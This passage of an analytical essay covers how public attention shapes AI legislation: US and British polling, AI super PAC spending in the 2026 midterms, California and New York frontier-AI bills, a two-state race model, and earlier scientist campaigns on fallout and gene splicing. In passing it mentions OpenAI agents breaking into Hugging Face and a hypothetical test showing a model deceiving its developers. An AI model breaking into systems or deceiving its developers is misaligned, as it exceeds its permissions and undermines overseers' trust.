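Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that one worry about AI need not crowd out another in people's minds, but a legislature's calendar is less roomy. The Reuters/Ipsos figures point to a more specific problem for campaigners:

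| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Support limits on building data centres | 69% | 43% |
| Support stricter regulation of AI | 80% | 61% |

A campaign that presents AI safety as a fight against data centres might put off Republicans who would accept rules for the models themselves. Data centres have brought AI into election campaigns, but there is little sign so far that the voters they drew in went on to demand controls on frontier models.

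### Neither party owns AI

Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its rivals to handle that issue. Neither American party owns AI. In July, Pew asked adults which party they agreed with on twelve policy areas. On AI, 22 percent chose the Democrats, 23 percent the Republicans and 51 percent neither. The next-highest share choosing neither was 33 percent, on the budget deficit.

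In a New York Times/Siena poll in September, 42 percent of respondents trusted the Republicans more on AI and 40 percent the Democrats. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, pointed out that this gap was within the margin of error, though AI was the only issue on which Republicans led at all. They led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30, which may reflect each age group's general party preference more than anything either party had done about AI. In this poll 82 percent picked a party, compared with 45 percent in Pew's. Many of the 82 percent were probably expressing a loose preference.

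Both parties are divided over AI. Trump has backed rapid development and attacked "doomers", while other Republicans have been more cautious. Rothschild described the Democrats as "all over the map". The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of Trump, have called for federal action.

This makes it hard to vote based on AI policy, even for someone who wants to. In the formula above, *g* depends on voters seeing a difference between the candidates. Party leaders have little reason to create one by campaigning on a subject that splits their own supporters. Low priority among voters and vague party positions can therefore reinforce each other.

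### Is AI becoming partisan?

In a poll that began in late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, the figures were about three-quarters and about half. If both polls are right, the gap grew from five points to roughly 25 in a little over four months, mostly because Republicans became less worried.

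Two polls by different organisations are weak evidence of a trend, because the organisations recruit people and word their questions differently. A real change is still plausible, because Trump spent part of September attacking people who warned about AI, and the political scientist Gabriel Lenz showed in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often adopt the policies of politicians they already support.

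AI's environmental impact, the subject that got AI into the campaign, may be part of the reason voters rank AI low. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that the share of Americans highly concerned about this impact had risen from 41 to 53 percent in a year, and that Democrats accounted for much of the increase. If people come to see AI as an environmental issue, they may divide by party, as they have on other environmental issues.

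Voters in both parties still hold fairly similar views on regulation. Most Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted stricter rules, and a third of them thought Trump's administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. Opinion on the speed of AI may be starting to divide by party, but majorities in both parties still want the government to act.

A partisan split over AI would probably do more harm than good, because only specialists can measure the danger. Parties do get issues noticed, and an election in which one promised strict rules and the other promised none would give voters a choice they lacked in 2026. But people would also start to judge warnings by who repeated them. A test result showing that a model had deceived its developers might sound like a Democratic talking point to half the country, and a Republican senator who took it seriously could face a primary challenge.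 Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a bill that lost one party's support would usually fail.

### Election spending and the Bores campaign

AI companies and their critics also tried to influence who won. American law lets a "super PAC" raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, got much of its money from OpenAI investors and an OpenAI executive. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry groups' aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour safety rules. The AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

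In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed the campaign finance records. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42 percent, supporting or opposing Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

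In one of its advertisements, Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration agents use. This suggests that the network's strategists did not expect Democrats to reject him for regulating AI. It is unclear how much the money affected the result, since both sides spent heavily and Lasher had worked for Jerry Nadler, the congressman who was giving up the seat. But even if the $21.3 million did not decide the race, a state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill may remember it.

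Bores said after his defeat that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He may have had an interest in saying so, but the industry's groups did become more careful. Sledge found that they changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million left. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules meant to show voters who is paying.

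The AI industry did poorly in the November elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the industry lost its biggest general-election bet there, and that most of the Republicans it supported also lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together, with joint spending of $250 million. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. They had put $74.7 million into the losing side of those races and $28.3 million into the winning side. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that their many victories came in safe seats.

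Public First's conclusion goes too far. Democrats did well across the country, so Republicans in close races were likely to lose, whatever their backers thought about AI. The results do show that money could not protect the industry's candidates from a bad year for their party.

### Britain and other countries

British voters are also concerned about AI but give it low priority. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. But when Ipsos asked Britons that August to name important issues facing the country, without giving them a list, 48 percent mentioned immigration, and AI ranked far below the top issues. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the promise hardly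 featured in the campaign.

Money plays a smaller part in Britain. The law limits a campaign group that is not a political party to spending less than £1 million in a general election, a small fraction of what American groups spent on Bores alone.

Concern about AI varies more between countries than people's priorities do. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of adults in Italy and the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16 percent were in South Korea. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. The leading answers were about the economy, work, governance and safety, according to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026). Politics came first in only nine countries, including the United States, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important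 problem, but not America's* (2026). The interviews ended before the AI incidents and resignations of 2026, but AI still ranked low in the United States after those events, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to rank higher in countries where people had heard less about them.

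## How public attention reaches legislation

Hardly any voters rank AI as their top issue, yet several legislatures have passed laws about it. Public attention can influence legislators by showing them what their constituents want, which some then vote for. Others fear that an opponent will use the issue against them, or see a chance to lead on an issue no one else has taken up. Legislators can also look negligent if they do nothing after a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a problem.

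The most direct evidence is about legislators who didn't know what voters thought. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They gave half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion, and because they were chosen at random, the information itself must have made the difference. Alexander Coppock later reanalyzed the data and put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate, on the theory that legislators passed the information to like-minded colleagues, but he withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016) after finding an error in his code.

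The New Mexico experiment involved legislators who already had to vote on a proposal, so it can't show that a poll would have brought the proposal to a vote. That step is harder for AI safety, because most federal AI bills fail before any legislator has to take a position on them.

Fear of losing votes is probably a weak motive for action on AI, because so few people base their vote on it. But politicians also worry about opinions that voters have not yet acted on. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key called this "latent opinion" and thought it was nearly the only kind that made politicians anxious. A legislator who ignores a warning about AI loses little today, but an opponent could quote the warning against them after a disaster.

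Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, tested how a scandal affects latent opinion. They showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In all four countries, the coverage increased both support for regulating technology companies and the importance people gave the issue. Anger seemed to explain part of the shift. People who came to see the issue as more important were also more willing to act on it politically, but this finding is only a correlation. The researchers measured opinions and did not examine effects on legislation.

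Some political scientists count an event as a focusing event only if officials and the public learn of it at the same time. Culpepper and colleagues drop that condition, pointing out that Goldman Sachs knew the markets were collapsing in 2008 well before most people did. Their looser definition suits AI better. OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face before the public did, and AI companies will know about most future incidents first, too.

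Battiston and colleagues found that political messages about AI did little to mobilise people, so a politician who wants to lead on AI can't count on public support. They suggest that this finding helps to explain why politicians hesitate to raise the subject.

### Why companies prefer quiet

The main finding of *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) is that business power falls as political salience rises, so companies usually do best on issues that voters ignore. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Few voters follow takeover law, so managers could settle much of it with officials in private, a process he called "quiet politics".

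*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes the process more fully. Governments often hand obscure issues to committees of experts, many of whom companies employ or appoint. News coverage is the main check on this corporate influence, because governments respond to voters only when they think voters are watching. But the public can watch only a few issues at once. On this account, AI in general could get a lot of public attention while little goes to the details that decide how much a law costs a company, such as the definition of an incident or the choice of auditor.

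Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) casts doubt on how much public attention can achieve. Gilens and Page took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each had happened within four years. As Bashir (2015) sets out, the preferences of people on middle incomes predicted the outcome well on their own, with a coefficient of 0.64. Once Gilens and Page added the preferences of affluent people and interest groups to the model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. If they are right, raising public awareness of AI risk will do little to change legislation unless affluent people or organised groups also take up the issue.

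The main problem with this finding is that affluent and middle-income people want nearly the same things, so it is hard to tell whom the government is following. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and middle-income people 87 times. Bashir simulated data with the same overlap and gave middle-income people a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20 percent of trials, the method behind the finding still produced an estimate of practically no influence for middle-income people.

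Gilens had tried to get round the overlap in earlier work by studying only policies on which income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produced a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds inside each of two groups vanishes when someone pools them. Six invented policies show how:

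| Policy | Low-income support | Affluent support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| E | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| F | 80% | 60% | 30% |

Affluent people support policies A, B and C more strongly, and low-income people support D, E and F more strongly. Within each set, a policy with 20 more points of support from either income group has a 10-point higher chance of adoption. But when a single line is fitted to all six policies, the chance of adoption rises by 0.64 points for each point of affluent support and by only 0.09 for each point of low-income support, which makes the government seem barely responsive to low-income people.

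The argument isn't over, because A and D have the same total support in the table, yet A is three times as likely to pass. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”?* (2026), saying it sounded close to what most people had taken from Gilens all along. Enns replied that nobody has explained the gap and that it isn't clearly an advantage. He accepts that these data can't settle whether government responds to some income groups more than others, but he claims that policy follows the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups. Gilens's reply to an earlier critique by Enns, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, distinguished having influence from happening to want what influential people want.

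"Little or no influence" is too strong a conclusion from this evidence. The evidence also reveals almost nothing about the founders of AI companies, because the "affluent" in the data are at the 90th income percentile. Enns puts their family income at about $155,000 in 2022, roughly the combined income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, so the data also leave out much of the quiet politics that Culpepper studied.

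### The 2023 warnings and Bletchley

In late March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, the British government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and no new AI law. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the extinction statement appeared. By early June, Sunak had announced the first global summit on AI safety.

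*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits experts' warnings with triggering rapid political action. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that made developers share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, and by May 2024 several governments had agreed to link theirs in a network.

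The order of events fits that account, but there were other causes. Millions of people had started using ChatGPT, and Sunak wanted Britain to matter in technology after leaving the European Union. British voters weren't demanding a summit, and worldwide searches for "AI extinction" barely changed when it took place. The warnings probably mattered most because they made a strange subject respectable for ministers, so that a prime minister could say "extinction" in public and cite hundreds of scientists.

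The declaration was not binding, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The British institute, which had a budget and technical staff, survived under a new name, the AI Security Institute. Downs expected institutions founded at the height of enthusiasm to last. A British law on frontier AI had still not reached Parliament by the end of 2025.

### California's two attempts

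The same warnings led more directly to a bill in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its co-sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the extinction statement. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

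Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener turned much of this into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
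| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | A share of the cost of training, in some cases 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 is a difficult case for the idea that public attention defeats business. Film stars, Nobel laureates and Elon Musk all took sides, but Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill, as the companies wanted. One possible explanation is that people who follow technology watched the dispute closely but few others noticed it. Newsom had little reason to think that many Californians would hold a veto against him. Attention did keep the subject on the agenda long enough for a second bill, and it may have made Newsom want something he could sign, but the second bill left out the audits that SB 1047 would have required.

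New York went through a similar process with a single bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after its sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with provisions close to California's. The agreement removed the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect in January 2027. Private bargaining weakened a bill that had passed in a public vote, as Culpepper would predict.

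### The 99 to 1 vote

The AI clause in the budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 is a clear example of quiet politics. The bill was more than a thousand pages long, and the clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had.

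Attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors and child-safety groups campaigned against the clause. Senators tried to save it, first by applying it only to states that wanted certain federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years. Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated the second compromise and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

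That count exaggerates the opposition. Once the clause was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by going on record for it, and even its chief backer, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Fear of extinction played only a small part, because the arguments that moved senators were about children, artists and states' rights. Still, public attention probably achieved more here than at Bletchley or in Sacramento, because opponents only had to block a measure, which is much easier in the American system than passing one. Bashir notes that in Gilens and Page's data, even changes that 80 percent of middle-income people supported happened only 47 percent of the time.

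Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Republican leaders again tried and failed to attach an override of state laws to a bill that Congress had to pass. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling two of his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. Such an order can threaten states with lawsuits or loss of funds, but it can't repeal their laws. When the White House published its framework in March 2026, Republicans in Congress were divided over it, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

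By then, supporters of overriding state laws had to offer more in return. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan had called the 2025 moratorium "bad policy" because it gave Congress another reason not to act, TechTarget reported, but her own draft paired the freeze with federal duties. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

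*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were discussing a further draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said that a resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the talks. Sixteen months earlier, the proposed override had offered almost nothing in return. States kept passing their own rules in the meantime.

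### Who writes the remedy

Public attention puts pressure on legislators to act on AI, but it doesn't settle what they should do. *‘It’s got everyone’s attention’*, a report from Congress in the spring of 2023, found no agreement there on what to do, how to do it, or even why. By that October, committees had held nearly three dozen hearings on AI that year, and members had introduced more than 30 bills, according to Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023). A year later, Axios' *AI regulation faces tough path post election* (2024) judged that the early urgency had faded.

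The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, with no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament could add such rules to a bill that was already well advanced, and the final law included them. This is an example of Kingdon's policy window. Washington saw the same burst of attention but had hardly any pending legislation to which such rules could be added.

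Legislators who haven't agreed on a remedy can still appear to act. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that governments often calm the public with gestures while organised groups keep the real benefits. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats produced a 253-page report with 85 recommendations, all of which its members co-sponsored, but few AI laws followed, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. The most prominent was the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced more bills, some promoting AI and some restraining it. Almost none were likely to pass, according to The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots*.

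A failed bill can still have an effect by becoming the draft for a later one, as SB 1047 did. A fair test of a measure is whether anyone outside the legislature has to behave differently afterwards. The Bletchley declaration fails this test. SB 53 passes, though not by much, because it required something the largest companies were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California required them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill partly on the ground that it would formalise existing practice.

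Companies are good at supplying draft legislation when legislators have none. Toscano and Stone report that soon after Trump's order of December 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, had a legislative proposal ready for Congress. A legislator with a small staff and a month to produce a bill will be tempted to start from such a draft.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now called regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a stricter standard: the industry must have pushed the rules away from the public interest, and anyone alleging capture should show both that it did so and that harm resulted. SB 53 doesn't clearly meet that standard. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual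 revenue, so it does little to keep small rivals out. But companies helped remove stronger provisions from its predecessor, and someone who thinks outside audits are essential could reasonably call that capture.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists for a 2024 study of how companies influence regulation. Agenda-setting was the most frequently mentioned channel, raised by 15 of them. Reporters cover companies that openly oppose a bill but rarely notice when companies supply the definitions that other people's bills depend on. Regulators without their own technical staff have few ways to check those definitions. Britain's institute may turn out to matter more for its ability to check them than for anything that happened at the summit.

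### Does publicity start a race?

Some people fear that warnings about AI backfire. A government that hears AI could become powerful enough to end civilisation may conclude that it must build such AI first. States would then keep racing even if they would all be safer stopping together.

Roussel and colleagues tested the logic with a game between two states that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state chooses to pause or to race. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing makes a state likelier to win but carries a 15 percent chance that its victory ends in loss of control, which costs both sides *C*. When the rivals are equally capable, a state whose rival is pausing does best to pause as well if

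$$C \ge \frac{W}{2(1-s)}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)-1$$

and it should pause even though its rival is racing if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{2(1-s)}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)-1$$

Here *s* is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and *σ* measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Putting in the values of *W* and *σ* that Roussel and colleagues use for their three main cases gives these thresholds for *C*:

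| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps some benefit (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first case, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, and both pause if it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the two governments trust each other. Self-interest therefore doesn't always require a race, so the usual argument that a moratorium is impossible doesn't hold in general.

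In the model, publicity can also weaken the case for a pause. A warning that raises officials' estimate of *C* favours a pause, but most warnings about frontier AI also describe enormous power, which raises *W*, and many describe superintelligence as close, which lowers *σ*. If a government comes to believe that the winner takes everything, so that *W* goes from 0.7 to 1, the level of *C* needed to keep it pausing alongside its rival doubles. The first case differs from the third only in greater confidence that superintelligence is achievable, and its threshold for pausing alone is four times as high.

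Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by including only two states, letting each move only once, and treating each as a single rational player that faces no elections. The 15 percent is their own estimate from expert surveys. They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing the orders, summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024, but they leave out Trump's revocation of Biden's order. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

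Official strategies give the racing objection some support. In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, two months after a DeepMind program beat the world's best Go player in China. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted superintelligence within the decade in his essay *Situational Awareness* and argued that the United States had to reach it before China. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the race with China as the dominant concern about AI in Congress by then, and the debate two years earlier as far more fearful.

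The timing doesn't fit well with the objection that warnings of extinction caused governments to race. In 2023, when the warnings were loudest, governments held a safety summit and invited China. Talk of a race took over in Washington after public interest in extinction had faded, a new president had taken office, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones. Competition had also begun before the warnings, as the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. AI victories at Go and cheap Chinese models probably did more than any open letter to start governments racing.

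Aschenbrenner's essay is the more troubling precedent because it was an insider's warning that told its readers to hurry. A government convinced of both AI's dangers and the rewards of building it first may still prefer a joint pause, but it would need a way to check that its rival had stopped training, and a public warning can't provide one.

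## Scientists' public warnings about fallout, gene splicing, ozone and climate

Scientists had been campaigning against nuclear tests in the air for six years when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop them in 1963. The two countries trusted each other very little, but neither had to take the other's word because each could detect the other's tests from a distance. Scientists also warned the public about gene splicing, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. American authorities adopted rules for gene splicing within two years of the first public warning. A treaty on ozone came thirteen years after the first warning, and governments still haven't brought climate change under control.

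### Fallout and the baby teeth of St. Louis

A nuclear explosion in the open air throws radioactive debris high into the atmosphere, and rain brings it down. Strontium-90, a substance in the debris, is chemically similar to calcium, so it passed from grass to cows, into milk and then into children's bones. Many people first heard of fallout in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, released nearly twice the expected energy and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

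In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling asked American scientists to join an appeal against nuclear testing. More than two thousand agreed within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine, and President Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence". In January 1958 Pauling took a petition with 9,235 signatures to the United Nations. Part of the petition, quoted by the Davidson Institute, was a political judgement that countries could still agree to control nuclear weapons while only three powers had them. One signer, the Harvard biologist Kenneth Thimann, told The Harvard Crimson that tests were a good thing to restrict because any breach "could be readily observed".

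In Pauling's petition, scientists told people what they believed. Barry Commoner, a biologist who had helped draft it, also wanted to give people the facts and let them decide about policy for themselves. He and others in St. Louis founded the Committee for Nuclear Information in 1958. That year the Public Health Service reported that the city's milk had more strontium-90 than milk from the other four cities it had tested, though it considered the level safe. The committee adopted a biochemist's suggestion to measure strontium-90 in baby teeth. The crown of a front tooth forms before birth and during the first year of life, and the strontium in it remains there afterwards.

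Few parents could picture a microscopic amount of strontium, but every family with young children had baby teeth. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey* describes sending forms home with schoolchildren until nearly every household with children in Greater St. Louis knew about the survey. The committee collected 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960. Children who sent in a tooth gave up fifty cents from the tooth fairy and received a button reading "I gave my tooth to science". The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) draws on letters that came with the teeth. One parent had heard from a doctor that freezing milk would halve its strontium-90. Another asked for any results on strontium "in our children and what it is doing". The letters show that some parents had begun to think of fallout as something inside their own children. Nobody seems to have measured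 whether taking part in the survey changed parents' views on nuclear testing.

Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published its first results in 1961. Her paper in *Science*, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, was based on 20,439 teeth and found that teeth took up strontium-90 in the same proportion as bone. Children born in 1954 had far more of it than those born in 1951. Later work by Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, showed that the amount in teeth followed the amount in local milk:

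$$C_T = K\,C_D$$

Here *C<sub>T</sub>* is the strontium-90 in the tooth's crown and *C<sub>D</sub>* the strontium-90 in milk, both per gram of calcium. For front teeth *K* was 0.63, so a rise of 10 units in milk meant a rise of about 6 in the teeth. The survey measured exposure and, as Mangano (2011) points out in *Incisors in the heartland*, never tried to estimate the health risk. Federal estimates of American deaths from fallout, about 11,000 to 15,000, came some forty years later.

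Popular accounts give the survey too much credit. Its best-known finding, a fifty-fold rise in strontium-90 between children born in 1950 and children born in 1963, can't have influenced a treaty signed in 1963, because the younger group didn't lose their front teeth until around 1970. Front teeth lost in 1963 came mostly from children born around 1956, and by Rosenthal's figures they contained only about a fifth as much strontium-90 as the later peak. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey also contributed to Eisenhower's temporary halt to testing, but that halt began in November 1958, a month before the survey.

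Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the survey's results to the Senate in 1963, and according to their son, President Kennedy telephoned Louise Reiss to discuss them. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963), the president told viewers that cancer in their children and grandchildren was "not a statistical issue". He added that nuclear tests polluted the air of all nations "without their knowledge and without their consent".

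Kennedy had other reasons too. Documents Burr and Montford collected show that he wanted above all to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments. The talks had stalled for years over inspections on Soviet soil. Late in the negotiations Kennedy was willing to consider five or six a year, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept two or three. The two sides avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal, since only those required inspectors. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* adds that Khrushchev agreed once his scientists had shown they could improve weapons underground. The American military chiefs accepted the treaty on similar terms, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

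Public support for a test ban had wavered. In late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted the halt in testing to continue. By July 1961, with tension rising over Berlin, the public approved of testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In a survey cited in *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970), 47 percent of women and 22 percent of men had no opinion on the treaty or had never heard of it.

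Public attention fell sharply afterwards. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64 percent of Americans called war, especially nuclear war, the most urgent national problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1965. Both superpowers kept testing underground and rapidly building weapons. The treaty had addressed the fallout contaminating milk, but the much larger danger of nuclear war remained.

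### Gene splicing from Asilomar to Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nearly all were scientists, but 16 journalists and four lawyers also attended.

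The scientists agreed that most of the work should resume, with stricter containment for more hazardous experiments, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this into official guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4. The scientists had concentrated on how to do the research safely and spent little time on whether people living near the laboratories should have a say.

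On June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a P3 laboratory, with restricted access and special waste disposal. A Harvard committee had already approved the plan, and according to The Harvard Crimson's *Town-gown relations*, "most people around here thought that would be an end to it". But some of the university's own biologists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard according to Cambridge Day, gladly gave them a public forum. The losing side in a private dispute had found a larger audience, a move Schattschneider would have recognised. Vellucci warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations.

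The council voted 5 to 4 in July for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and appointed its nine members, whereas today's citizen panels usually draw members by lot. None of the nine did scientific research, though several worked in public health, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Strike's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* reports that the council extended the moratorium while the board studied the evidence. It also reports that 500 people came to a church during that time to hear two Harvard biologists debate the research, with George Wald arguing against it and Matthew Meselson for it.

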